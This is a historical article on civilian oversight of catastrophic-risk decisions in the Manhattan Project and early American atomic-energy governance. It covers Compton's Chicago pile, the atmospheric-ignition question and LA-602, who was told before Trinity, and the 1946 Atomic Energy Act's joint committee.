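# Civilian oversight of catastrophic-risk decisions in secret and military technology projects

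## What is being decided, and who could decide it

Some secret and military technology projects have carried a catastrophic risk, meaning a real or suspected chance of harm on a national or global scale, up to human extinction. Civilian oversight of such a project means that people outside the armed forces, and ideally outside the project, learn of the risk, examine it and have some power to refuse it. Who should hold that power has been in dispute since the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Most documented cases are American, at least partly because the United States has opened so many of its files, so thinner records elsewhere don't mean that other countries ran smaller risks.

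The problem arose as early as the project's first large experiment. In the autumn of 1942 Arthur Compton, a Nobel laureate and dean at the University of Chicago, was trying to produce the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom sets off others. He had picked a forest site about 25 miles from the city, but a strike delayed construction. Enrico Fermi, the physicist in charge of the reactor, proposed building it under the stands of the university's disused football ground instead. Fermi calculated that the reaction would take some minutes to double its power, which would leave plenty of time to bring it back under control. Compton checked the calculations and told him to go ahead.

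Compton did not ask the university's president, Robert Maynard Hutchins, for permission. The University of Chicago's *Race to the first nuclear chain reaction* (2017) quotes the explanation in Compton's memoir. Compton acknowledged that the rules clearly required him to ask, but he argued that Hutchins, a lawyer, could not have judged the hazards for himself. Because Hutchins was responsible for the university's welfare, Compton reasoned, he could only have said no, "and this answer would have been wrong".

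The reactor, Chicago Pile-1, worked on 2 December and injured no one. According to the University of Chicago's *First nuclear reactor explained*, nobody had told the mayor or any other elected official. Whether Hutchins knew is still disputed. The feared accident would have struck one city, so the pile was not a catastrophic risk, but Compton's reasoning would apply equally if a country or the planet were at stake.

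### Building, testing and using

"Developing a weapon" covers at least three decisions: whether to build the technology at all, whether to run a test that might itself cause a disaster, and whether to use the result. The first atomic test, Trinity, would have caused such a disaster in 1945 if a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Use differs from the other two because the harm is deliberate and falls mainly on an enemy, and because there are laws of war and a chain of command to argue about. A disaster during development would be an accident, and it would fall on citizens of the country running the project and on bystanders who may never have heard of it, so oversight of catastrophic risk is mostly about building and testing.

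Of those two, the decision to build is much harder to identify. "No single decision created the American atomic bomb project," the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) concludes. Anyone who wanted to refuse the bomb would therefore have had trouble finding the moment to do it. President Roosevelt took tentative steps in late 1939, approved a key report in January 1942 and authorised the full-scale plants on 28 December 1942. On 1 December, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the Army, had already told the chemical company DuPont to start design and construction. The next day, Fermi's pile showed that a chain reaction was possible.

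A test has a date, a place and a person who gives the order, so it is a more natural target for review. But Undark's *For Science That Comes With Risks, a Key Question*, a survey of who controls dangerous research, reports that some critics think choosing to do the research at all pushes a field towards riskier work, however safe the particular experiment. If so, a reviewer who looks only at the next test could approve every step towards something they would have rejected as a whole.

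### Estimating a risk and accepting it

A risk estimate is a judgement of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. These are questions of fact, and the people who understand the technology are usually best placed to answer them. Risk acceptance is the decision that the estimated risk is worth running, which depends on values and on who has the authority to decide.

Suppose, hypothetically, that every competent physicist agrees that a test has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive, which amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Physicists can calculate that probability, but the calculation cannot settle whether a shorter war is worth 8,000 expected deaths, whether expected deaths are the right measure when the bad outcome is human extinction, or whether one government may impose the risk on people who gain nothing from the test. A physicist may have thoughtful opinions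 on these questions, but the calculation gives them no extra authority.

Compton treated estimating the risk and accepting it as the same question. Hutchins could not check Fermi's calculation, which is a good reason not to ask him for a risk estimate, but it does not show that Compton could accept the risk on everyone's behalf. Compton could fairly reply that Hutchins would have been weighing the good of a university when the real stakes were a war and a city. This makes Hutchins the wrong person to ask, but it does not justify Compton making the decision himself.

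Experts can also have a stake in their own estimates. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Norman Hilberry’s Interview* (1965), Compton's deputy, Norman Hilberry, recalled that a DuPont executive had put the chance of making the scheme work at no more than one in a hundred. A review committee that included DuPont's people was on its way, and the laboratory badly wanted a working pile by the time it arrived. Hilberry remembered no fear. Fermi had predicted the instrument reading for each position of the control rod, and he spent most of the day checking the predictions one step at a time, ready to stop at any deviation. The estimate was good, but it came from people who very much needed that answer, and an outsider would have had difficulty judging whether it was sound.

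Officials can present a decision to accept a risk as if it were an estimate of that risk. In September 1967 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, announced a limited system of interceptor missiles to protect the country against a Chinese nuclear attack. He had opposed it in private, but President Johnson had given way to the military chiefs, congressional committees and the threat of attacks from Richard Nixon in the coming election. In the speech McNamara cited seven eminent government scientists, all of whom opposed a heavier system aimed at Soviet missiles. *Advising or Legitimizing*, a critical account of how governments use scientific advisers, points out that he did not mention that six of them had opposed the limited system too. Listeners could easily have mistaken a political choice for a technical one.

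### Who could decide

Project scientists know the most and often decide first, sometimes without realizing that they are making a decision. Military commanders control the site, the money and the schedule. A civilian agency can take over that role, as the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) did for American nuclear weapons from 1947 to 1975. Civilian control means that officials outside the armed forces hold this authority. The head of government can overrule all of them, but only if someone reports the decision to him. Legislative oversight is the power of a parliament or congress to be informed about a project and to question, fund, delay or forbid it. Courts can order the release of a document or halt a test, but only after someone who knows about the project sues.

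Other states may bear as much of the harm as the country that runs the test. They have no vote on it and can respond only through protest, treaties and espionage. In the 1940s, as Undark notes, Soviet spies learned of the bomb before most members of Congress did.

Being a civilian is not enough alone to make any of these deciders trustworthy. Compton and Fermi were civilians, and so was Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, who defended a revised version of the missile system before a Senate subcommittee in 1969. Senator J. William Fulbright told him that nearly every witness from outside the Pentagon thought it was not much good. Laird urged him to hear other scientists, also from outside the Pentagon. Fulbright asked whether there were any who were not contractors and did not work for Laird, and Laird promised a list.

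The list named eight people, and the subcommittee invited four of them. According to *Advising or Legitimizing*, Detlev Bronk had chaired the Pentagon's top science advisory committee, Edward Teller was associate director of the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, Eugene Wigner had sat on an AEC advisory committee, and Gordon MacDonald was a member of the committee Bronk had chaired. Bronk declined, calling his opinions "dangerously unqualified". The other three supported the president's decision and did not try to answer the technical objections.

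Ties like these don't determine what a person will think. Herbert York, who testified against the missile system that year, had directed Livermore and then supervised all military research at the Pentagon. He had left both jobs by then, which may matter more than having held them. In an outside review, people who neither run a project nor answer to those who do examine its risks. A civilian, including a company executive, can fail to meet that condition as easily as a general. Undark reported in late 2024 that the heads of a few American companies largely held the power to assess the risks of artificial intelligence and to decide whether they were worth taking.

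### How secrecy shortens the list

None of these people can refuse a risk that they don't know about. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in 1953 that the number of people who effectively influence a policy can hardly exceed the number who have the information to act on it.

Officials keep information secret mainly by classifying it as confidential, secret or top secret and restricting access according to the level. In the United States, the main rules are in the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), so the president writes them. Congress has let the executive branch set much of this policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. To see classified files, a person must be eligible, sign a non-disclosure agreement and have a "need to know", as The IT Law Wiki summarises the order, so a security clearance alone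 is not enough. The last condition is the difficult one for a would-be reviewer, because the executive branch also decides who needs to know.

Nuclear information is subject to stricter secrecy rules. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, data on making atomic weapons are secret from the moment they exist, whoever produces them. On a strict reading, an independent physicist who worked out a new danger at home could be holding a state secret.

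Compartmentation goes further and divides secret work so that each person knows only what their own task requires. In *Loose Talk*, a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, Shapin (2021) reports Wellerstein's guess that perhaps 1 per cent of the Manhattan Project's employees knew before Hiroshima that the goal was an atomic weapon. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, persuaded Groves to let the leading scientists there talk across divisions for the sake of technical progress, but this brought in nobody from outside. As the project neared success, Groves counted seven members of Congress who officially knew about the bomb. Vice-President Harry Truman learned of it only when Roosevelt's death made him president.

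The project's leaders wanted secrecy partly to keep Germany from learning about the bomb. Shapin writes that they also worried that if too many American officials knew, the politicians who controlled the funding might decide the bomb was a waste of money. According to the Department of Energy history, secrecy's one overwhelming advantage was that leaders could make decisions with little regard for normal peacetime politics, though a supporter of legislative oversight would call that its main drawback.

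The modern successor to these arrangements is the special access program, a US classified programme with stricter access limits than its classification level requires. Such programmes can contain compartments and sub-compartments. The government acknowledges that some programmes exist but classifies the existence of others, as it once did with Timber Wind, a nuclear rocket project.

Section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code governs what the Defense Department must tell Congress about its programmes. The department must notify the defence committees of both houses before it starts a programme, and then wait 30 days. The section also calls for yearly reports on each programme's costs and milestones and a justification for each new programme, although according to a note printed with the text, the annual reporting duty ended on 31 December 2021. The secretary of defence may leave required information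 out of a report, case by case, after finding that including it would harm national security. That information then goes only to the chairman and the senior minority member of each defence committee. The Federation of American Scientists counts eight such members, but the statute also lists two defence subcommittees, so a literal reading would allow up to twelve of the 535 members of Congress.

The head count is probably a smaller problem than what Section 119 leaves out. The section requires notice to the committees but not their consent. The reports must give a brief description, milestones, costs, similar existing programmes and the reason for the special designation. They need not cover danger, so a committee could receive a complete report and learn nothing about a catastrophic risk.

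Moving a programme to a civilian agency does not loosen these rules. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for American warheads, works under a parallel section in Title 50 of the U.S. Code (War and National Defense). Its administrator may waive even the advance notice to the full committees and the 30-day wait, which section 119 does not allow the secretary of defence to do.

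Checks within the executive branch have gaps as well. The Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the government's classification system, has the authority to review special access programs. When the Air Force reissued its policy on these programs in 2017, it did not acknowledge that authority. The office's director called the omission an error, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *US Air Force Updates Policy on Special Access Programs* (2017).

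### Four questions for every case

Because titles and organisation charts are a poor guide, it helps to ask the same four questions about each project: who knew of the risk, who estimated it, who accepted it, and who could have stopped the work.

For the Chicago pile, the answers changed within a few days in November 1942. At first, only people in Compton's laboratory knew where he was building it. Then the S-1 Executive Committee, the scientific committee over the project, found out. Compton had told neither the committee nor Groves, and the Department of Energy history records "a brief scare" at the thought of a runaway reaction in a crowded city. Groves and a group of scientists took several days to satisfy themselves that the danger was small. This gave the pile a second risk estimate, which Compton had not arranged. But it was not outside review, because the group included Oppenheimer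 and Ernest Lawrence, who led another branch of the same project.

Compton had accepted the risk alone, and Groves in effect accepted it again by letting the work go on. Fermi could have stopped the work at any step, and Hilberry stood ready on the day with an axe to cut the rope that held up a safety rod. Groves, the committee and Roosevelt all had the authority to stop it. Hutchins could have refused the use of his football ground, and the mayor could at least have objected, but Compton never asked either of them.

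## The Manhattan Project and the fear of igniting the atmosphere, 1942–1946

Before Compton approved the Chicago pile, he had already heard of a far larger danger, that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theoretical physicists at the University of California, Berkeley, to work out what an atomic bomb would do. One of them, Edward Teller, was already thinking about a second weapon, the "Super", which later became the hydrogen bomb. An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. The Super would use the heat of fission to start fusion, in which light nuclei merge and release energy, as they do in the sun. Teller wondered whether that heat might also start fusion in the nitrogen that makes up most of the air, or in the hydrogen in seawater. If each layer then heated the next enough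 to make it react too, one bomb could end all life on Earth.

Hans Bethe, another member of the group, thought the idea was wrong. In 1939 he had worked out the main fusion reactions in the sun, and few people were better placed to judge. "I didn't believe it from the first minute," he said in a 1982 interview quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. He found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation and concluded that two nitrogen nuclei were very unlikely to penetrate each other and react. By his account, Teller soon agreed.

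Oppenheimer took the question to his superior, Compton, before Bethe had settled it. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, describe how he took the train from Berkeley to Chicago, met Compton at the station, and drove with him to Compton's holiday home on Otsego Lake in Michigan. In his memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), Compton recalled thinking that Nazi slavery would be better than a chance of "drawing the final curtain on mankind". He also recalled the condition that unless the physicists could firmly conclude that no bomb would set off the atmosphere or the oceans, "those bombs must never be made" (quoted via a later book in Salisbury CND's *Trinity Bomb Test*, 2025).

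Two physicists, meeting beside a lake, settled on this strict rule for accepting a catastrophic risk. They also agreed, according to Wiescher and Langanke, that only further experiments could confirm that the air was safe. But when the project tested its first bomb, at the Trinity site in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the firm conclusion Compton wanted had to come from theory.

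### Why the air does not burn

It is hard to reconstruct exactly what the theorists had on paper by then. Teller and a colleague, Emil Konopinski, apparently wrote an unpublished report on the question in 1943. The full argument that survives is a secret Los Alamos report called *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, usually known as LA-602. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller dated it 14 August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity. The wartime reasoning was probably similar, but Oppenheimer could not have read LA-602 itself before the test.

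Atomic nuclei repel one another because they all carry a positive charge. Two can fuse if they collide fast enough to overcome the repulsion, and quantum mechanics allows a few slower pairs to fuse as well. Nuclei move faster in a hotter gas, so the worry was that a bomb might heat the air enough for its nuclei to fuse. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concentrated on nitrogen, because it makes up most of the air and its nuclei break up more easily than those of oxygen. In the worst reaction they considered likely, two nitrogen nuclei form a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus and release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), compared with about 200 MeV from splitting one plutonium nucleus.

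Some of the released energy goes to neighbouring nuclei and keeps the air hot. The rest passes to electrons, which are thousands of times lighter. An electron gives off X-rays whenever a nucleus deflects it, and because air is transparent to these X-rays, their energy leaves the hot region for good. The fire can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than the X-rays carry it away. The three physicists expressed this balance as a "safety factor":

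**safety factor = energy lost per second ÷ energy gained per second**

Above 1, the burning air cools and goes out. Below 1, it gets hotter and the reaction can spread.

To calculate the gains, they needed to know how often colliding nitrogen nuclei react. They had no measurements, so they adopted what they called a policy of "exaggerating the dangers". They assumed that every sufficiently energetic collision would cause a reaction, which gave each nucleus a cross section, or effective target area, of about 2 barns (2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). They also assumed that each reaction would release the full 17.7 MeV, although some would release less. Steam raised by a bomb over the sea might add hydrogen to the air, but they concluded that this could not add much to the energy from nitrogen.

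Even on these assumptions, the losses always exceeded the gains, by a factor of thousands at low temperatures. But this safety factor fell quickly as the temperature rose, because hotter nuclei overcome their repulsion more often. At around 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees, it was only about 1.6. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called this fall the one "disquieting" feature of their result.

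A bomb could not heat the air enough to make a margin of 60 per cent alarming. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the air around a nuclear explosion reaches only a few million degrees, tens of thousands of times too cool. The heat would also have to fill a large volume, because fusion fragments would escape from a small one before passing on their energy. LA-602 puts the radius of the necessary sphere at 57 metres. Heating that much air to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of material, even if all the energy went into the air, and the three physicists expected no more than 1 per cent of it to do so. The Trinity bomb fissioned about one kilogram, which on these figures was too little by a factor of roughly a hundred million.

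A larger hot region would also lose energy because escaping X-rays would collide with fast electrons and carry off some of the electrons' energy. This is a form of Compton scattering, named after the same Arthur Compton. LA-602 concludes in its summary that this scattering would make a chain reaction in air impossible, even with bombs of more than 1,000 cubic metres.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were more cautious on the last page than in the summary. They could not exclude "some other less simple mode of burning". They added that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause an earth shock and radioactive contamination that would be catastrophic worldwide. They still thought it unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, but wrote that "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" made further work "highly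 desirable".

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee carried out the missing experiments in the 1950s, using an accelerator it had built to measure how readily nitrogen, oxygen and similar nuclei fuse. Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who made the measurements and later the laboratory's director, recalled that for security reasons nobody directly told the experimenters what the data were for. Compartmentation had therefore extended to the people checking whether a bomb could burn the atmosphere. They might have made the same measurements if they had known about the danger, but without knowing they could hardly suggest a better test. The results were reassuring because fusion was less likely than assumed in LA-602.

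In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, studied what it would take for a nuclear explosion to ignite a planet's atmosphere or oceans. They found that no explosion could start a self-spreading detonation in the Earth's actual air or oceans. A 20-million-megaton bomb could ignite a hypothetical ocean with twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, released about 50 megatons.

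### Three in a million

Many people know the episode through a number that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Buck wrote that Compton told her he would not have proceeded if calculation had shown a chance of more than about three in a million that the bomb would vaporise the Earth. "Calculation proved the figures slightly less," she added, and the project continued. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage.

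In Buck's account, three in a million was a threshold for accepting the risk. She also implied that the physicists' estimate of the risk was just below this threshold, but she did not give the estimate. Later writers conflated the two. In 1975 Horace Dudley, a radiation physicist at the University of Illinois, cited three in a million in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* while warning of an "ultimate catastrophe". Horgan (2023), in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, gives the number as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

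Bethe replied to Dudley in the same journal that there had never been any such probability: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

Bethe was probably right that no calculation had produced the number. LA-602 compares energy losses with energy gains but does not give a probability of ignition. In 1991 Bethe told Horgan that Compton had seen neither his calculations nor Konopinski's much better ones. Buck's article is also weak evidence, since Nautilus points out that many of Compton's remarks in it repeat his memoir almost word for word. Even Daniel Ellsberg, the former military analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers and severely criticized the decision to test, told The Real News Network that the figure came "almost out of the air".

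Compton had made the bomb conditional on a firm conclusion, though, and Bethe, who supplied much of that conclusion, believed that Compton never read the work. If Bethe was right, someone may still have told Compton the result, but Compton would then have been relying on a calculation he had not checked, as he had expected Hutchins to do.

Nor does "impossible" settle everything about 1945.

 

The laws of physics determine whether a nuclear explosion can ignite the atmosphere, so a physicist who has correctly shown that it can't may fairly call ignition impossible. But before the test, the physicists might have been mistaken, and the chance of that could easily have been larger than any risk they were calculating.

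If Compton did set a limit of three in a million, he set it for all of the about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, which comes to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. The condition in his memoir allowed no risk at all. Apart from Oppenheimer at the lake, there is no sign that anyone else had a say in choosing between these standards.

### How worried the physicists were

Ellsberg argued in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that the physicists had not ruled out ignition by the time of Trinity. A blog post, *When Scientists Gambled with Mankind's Destruction* (2018), quotes his main evidence. Enrico Fermi, the best experimental physicist at the 1942 discussions, did not accept Bethe's assurance that ignition was impossible. David Hawkins, the Manhattan Project's official historian, told Ellsberg that no calculation before Trinity had shown the chance to be zero. Hawkins said that even if one had, the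 experimentalists would have known it could contain an error or leave something out.

Ellsberg also quotes a source who remembered Fermi saying before the test that ignition would be a miracle and that the chance of a miracle was about 10 per cent. Ellsberg treats this as a real estimate, but it sounds much more like a joke, and Fermi was certainly making jokes at around that time. He offered to take bets on whether the bomb would destroy the world or only New Mexico, which Bethe remembered as an attempt to relieve the tension. Ellsberg's more serious point is that Fermi worried that there might be an effect nobody had thought of, and a joke about miracles is consistent with that.

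In his technical history of the project, written in 1947, Hawkins concluded that "science and common sense" assured the impossibility of igniting the atmosphere. That text contains no hint of the doubt he expressed to Ellsberg decades later. Both accounts could be true if he meant that the physics was convincing but fell short of proof.

Two pieces of evidence suggest that people close to the project had not entirely dismissed the possibility of igniting the atmosphere. James Conant, the chemist who helped direct the project from Washington, was stunned by how long the flash at Trinity lasted. For an instant he thought the atmosphere had caught fire, a possibility that people around him had joked about minutes earlier. In October 1945 Teller wrote to Fermi that "the risks were greater when the first atomic bomb was tested" than they would be with the Super, because the physicists had then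 been extrapolating further from known facts. But Teller was trying to win support for the Super, so he had a reason to make Trinity look riskier.

The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment that Horgan published, takes a position between Bethe and Ellsberg that seems the fairest. He suspects that Bethe, tired of the subject after the exchange with Dudley, played down both the work and the lingering concern. He doesn't accept Ellsberg's whole argument but thinks it shows that the danger was harder to dismiss in 1945 than Bethe later claimed. Norris (2018), in *Daniel Ellsberg’s Essential Truths About Our Nuclear Age*, summarises the chance in Ellsberg's account as "negligible" but not zero, which is much lower than one in ten.

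### Who was told

Ellsberg's second charge matters more for oversight. He found no evidence that the scientists ever raised the danger with civilian authorities, and he concluded that they had decided among themselves that the risk was acceptable.

Civilian authorities approved the Trinity test. In 1987 an Energy Department official told a House committee that Roosevelt had approved it, then learned that Roosevelt had died before it took place. The department asked one of its historians to investigate. *The President and the Atomic Bomb* (Anders, 1988) presents the evidence from General Groves's office files. On 30 December 1944 Groves and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, met Roosevelt for a little over thirty minutes. According to Groves's notes, the president approved an August progress report in which Groves had written that it would "probably be desirable to make a full scale test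 explosion". On 25 April 1945 the two men briefed Truman for forty-five minutes. Truman did not object to the plans, and Groves later described Truman's role as "noninterference".

Anders concludes that both presidents approved Trinity. The evidence is thin, especially for Roosevelt, because Anders himself thinks the meeting probably did not discuss the test. He also worked for a department that had repeatedly assured Congress of Roosevelt's approval, though he presents his documents openly enough for readers to judge.

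None of the discussions he describes mentions the atmosphere. Groves's reports dealt with schedules and the size of the explosion, and in December 1944 he expected the type of bomb later tested at Trinity to yield only about 500 tons of TNT. The meetings also covered leaks to France, ore supplies and relations with the Soviet Union. As far as the documents show, a president who approved a test on this basis did not know about the risk of ignition, and so had not accepted it.

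The documents cannot prove that nobody told him. Groves preferred spoken instructions and ran a small headquarters with no secretariat to record decisions, so a conversation could easily have gone unrecorded. An opinion piece by Salisbury CND claims that Groves officially forbade the test unless the scientists declared the global risk to be zero, but Anders, who was looking for high-level decisions about the test, mentions no such order.

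Ellsberg's charge needs one correction, because Compton and Conant were both civilians. Conant sat on the project's top policy group with Stimson, Vice-President Henry Wallace, the science administrator Vannevar Bush and General George Marshall. His reaction at Trinity shows that at least one civilian near the top of government had heard of the danger by July 1945. There is no sign that any elected official had, or that Conant or anyone else treated it as a matter for the policy group to decide. The seven members of Congress who officially knew about the bomb could have asked about its dangers, but nothing suggests that anyone mentioned this one to them.

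The reasons for accepting the risk had also changed. In 1942 Compton weighed it against a Nazi victory, but Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, ten weeks before Trinity. Ellsberg argued that the project could have finished developing the bomb without testing it, since only an explosion could ignite anything. However, the war against Japan continued, and by 1945 the physicists were far more confident that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Weighing these considerations was a job for someone with authority over the war, who would have had to know that there was a decision to make.

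Scientists who tried to send other warnings upward had little success. In the spring and summer of 1945, a committee led by the physicist James Franck urged restraint in using the bomb on Japan, as did Leo Szilard in a petition. Ellsberg told The Real News Network that neither the committee's report nor the petition reached Truman. A physicist who wanted to warn the president of a remote danger to the atmosphere would have had to use the same channels.

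### What Hitler heard

In Germany, by contrast, a similar fear reportedly reached the head of government. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, discussed atomic research with the physicist Werner Heisenberg in 1942. In his 1970 memoir, Speer wrote that he had asked whether scientists could keep a fission reaction under control with absolute certainty, or whether it might continue as a chain reaction, and that Heisenberg gave him no final answer. Speer recalled that Hitler "was plainly not delighted" at the thought of ruling a planet that had become a glowing star. Hitler sometimes joked that scientists might one day set the globe on fire, though he did not expect to live to see it.

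Speer was asking about runaway fission, a different danger from the fusion in the air that Teller had asked about. Ellsberg says that the danger was a factor in Hitler's decision not to go ahead with a bomb. Nautilus disputes this and attributes the decision to German scientists' doubts that they could deliver a weapon in time to affect the war. Speer's account only modestly supports Ellsberg's claim. Speer writes that his reports confirmed Hitler's view that there was "not much profit in the matter", and that Hitler disliked the prospect of a burning planet and joked about it.

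This was a poor model of oversight, because Speer, the armaments minister, passed on a vague answer to a dictator and no independent scientist examined it. Still, if Speer remembered correctly, he told Hitler about the possibility of a planetary disaster, while the surviving American records don't show that anyone told Roosevelt or Truman.

### Bridgman's objection

The first known challenge from outside the project came in early 1946, when the US military was preparing Operation Crossroads, a series of tests in the Pacific that would include an underwater explosion. Percy Bridgman, who won the Nobel Prize in physics that year for his work on high pressures, wrote to Bethe to ask whether a bomb might start a fusion reaction in the water.

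Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he objected to the reasoning. He wrote that "even the best human intellect" could not imagine everything that might happen in new territory, and that to an outsider the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak. He did not really expect the world to end, and was more afraid that the public would later find out how flimsy the safety argument had been, turn against science in general and suppress its freedom.

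Compton had dismissed Hutchins in 1942 because a lawyer could not check the physics. Bridgman admitted that he could not fully check it either, but he could still ask whether the argument was strong enough given the stakes. He could ask only because Hiroshima had made the bomb public and the military had announced its next tests. Before Trinity, a physicist in his position would not have known there was anything to object to.

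Norris Bradbury, who had succeeded Oppenheimer at Los Alamos, forwarded the letter to Groves on 13 March 1946. Two days later the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published an article by Bethe on whether air or water could explode. The tests went ahead in July, and it is not clear that the letter changed anything about them. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller finished LA-602, the fullest surviving statement of the safety argument, after the underwater test that had worried the outsider who wrote the letter. Wellerstein has wondered whether the letter prompted them to write it. The dates fit, but there is no direct evidence.

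### Right, but unreviewed

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits the physicists with taking Teller's question seriously, when other teams might have laughed it off, and with assigning excellent people to it. He criticizes the conditions in which they worked. Secrecy ruled out external review, so the calculation got less outside checking than an ordinary academic paper does. The scientists also wanted the bomb for their country, which made them vulnerable to motivated thinking. Ord doubts that one nation, let alone a handful of its scientists, had the right to decide for the rest of humanity that the checking was good enough.

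Defenders can reply that the physicists checked carefully and were right. Horgan writes that if the world depended on a calculation, he would trust Bethe with it as much as any physicist he has interviewed. The measurements at Oak Ridge and the work by Weaver and Wood later supported the physicists' conclusion. A wartime project could also hardly have invited outside reviewers without increasing the risk that Germany would learn about the bomb.

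Ord answers the first part of this by pointing to Castle Bravo, a 1954 test with three times the yield that Los Alamos had predicted. An error of that size in the energy gained from nitrogen would have wiped out the safety factor of 1.6. It would have made no practical difference to Trinity, which was short of the necessary energy by a factor of about a hundred million. The comparison is therefore a good reason to distrust expert calculations in general, but a weaker reason to think that this one was close to failing. But only someone who could see the calculation could have judged how close it was, and in 1945 everyone who could see it worked for the project.

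Secrecy was a better reason for not publishing the calculation than for not having someone else repeat it. Ord suggests that a separate team of cleared physicists could have worked on the problem, alongside a red team assigned to make the strongest case against going ahead. Groves had already obtained a second opinion on the Chicago pile, which threatened only one city. Teller, who had first raised the danger to the atmosphere, also helped write the report that dismissed it. He badly wanted to build the Super, which would have been unthinkable if the danger were real. In 1951, before the first full test of a hydrogen bomb, he asked a group under the physicist Gregory Breit to redo the calculation from first principles. They improved some of the methods and reached essentially the same answer.

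## The Atomic Energy Commission and the joint committee of Congress, 1946–1977

No elected official appears to have known before the Trinity test that physicists had worried the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The bombing of Hiroshima made the weapon public three weeks after the test, and members of Congress who had voted money for it without knowing it existed began to argue about who should control it. The law they passed in 1946 gave the eighteen members of a joint committee a legal right to know what the bomb-makers were doing. Over the next three decades, the committee exposed one serious danger that the armed forces had tolerated. It also pushed for the hydrogen bomb harder than almost anyone else in government.

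### The fight over the bill

The War Department wrote the first serious bill, which Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced on 3 October 1945 at the Truman administration's request. It would have put a powerful commission, close to the military, in charge of atomic research for weapons, industry and medicine. Several senators objected even to sending the bill to the Military Affairs Committee, because this would suggest that atomic energy was "to be used only as a war instrument". The Congressional Research Service's 2004 study of the resulting joint committee, *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, describes the dispute in detail.

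Manhattan Project scientists lobbied for civilian control. Bridger (2011), in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, counts this as the only one of their main political goals on which they had some success. Shortly after the House committee approved the May–Johnson bill in November, Truman privately withdrew his support for a different reason. The bill gave the commission's administrator broad authority and made it very hard for a president to dismiss him or the commissioners.

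Brien McMahon, a first-term Democratic senator from Connecticut, introduced a rival bill on 20 December. It proposed a civilian commission whose members the president could remove, but the final version allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Senate passed the bill on 1 June 1946, the House followed on 20 July, and Truman signed it on 1 August.

Congress spent most of the floor debate on patents, private enterprise and whether civilians could keep atomic secrets. Hardly anyone discussed the joint committee that would oversee the new agency. Representative Clare Boothe Luce said that many members were torn between fear for national security and distaste for the commission's "vast dictatorial domestic powers". The Congressional Research Service suggests that this unease may explain why so many accepted a committee with such strong oversight powers.

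### What the 1946 Act created

The U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* transferred the Manhattan Project's bombs, plants and secrets to an Atomic Energy Commission of five full-time members, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The commission could make bombs only with the president's "express consent and direction", which it had to obtain at least once a year. Its first members signed *The Initial Report of the Commission* (Lilienthal, Bacher and colleagues, 1947). Four years earlier, Compton had thought a lawyer unfit to judge a reactor, but the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, was a lawyer who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company.

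The armed forces kept a strong position inside the civilian agency. The head of the division responsible for weapons had to be a military officer. A Military Liaison Committee had a right to full information on military matters. If it objected to a commission action, the secretary of war or of the navy could take the dispute to the president. The Act also set up a General Advisory Committee of nine civilians, paid $50 a day, to advise on scientific and technical questions.

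Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had nine senators and nine representatives, and no more than five from either house could belong to the same party. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities. Every bill that mainly concerned atomic energy went to the committee, which could compel testimony and documents and hire as many experts as it thought necessary. Its staff averaged about 20 people, all cleared for secret work, at a time when the law limited most committees to four professionals and six clerks.

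Unlike the secretary of defence today, who has this power under section 119, the commission could not withhold a sensitive programme from most committee members. In 1954 Congress extended the duty to inform to the Defense Department's atomic work and ordered every other agency to answer the committee's requests for information on atomic work. From 1951 some decisions, such as sharing atomic data with another country, had to be submitted to the committee 30 days before they took effect, which gave it time to block them. By 1963 the commission needed an authorisation bill from the committee for all its activities. If the House and Senate passed different versions, members of the same committee negotiated the compromise.

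These rights set the eighteen members apart from the rest of Congress. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without finding out how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them. When the military refused to tell his Foreign Relations subcommittee where it had placed weapons overseas, he arranged to join the joint committee and learned the locations there.

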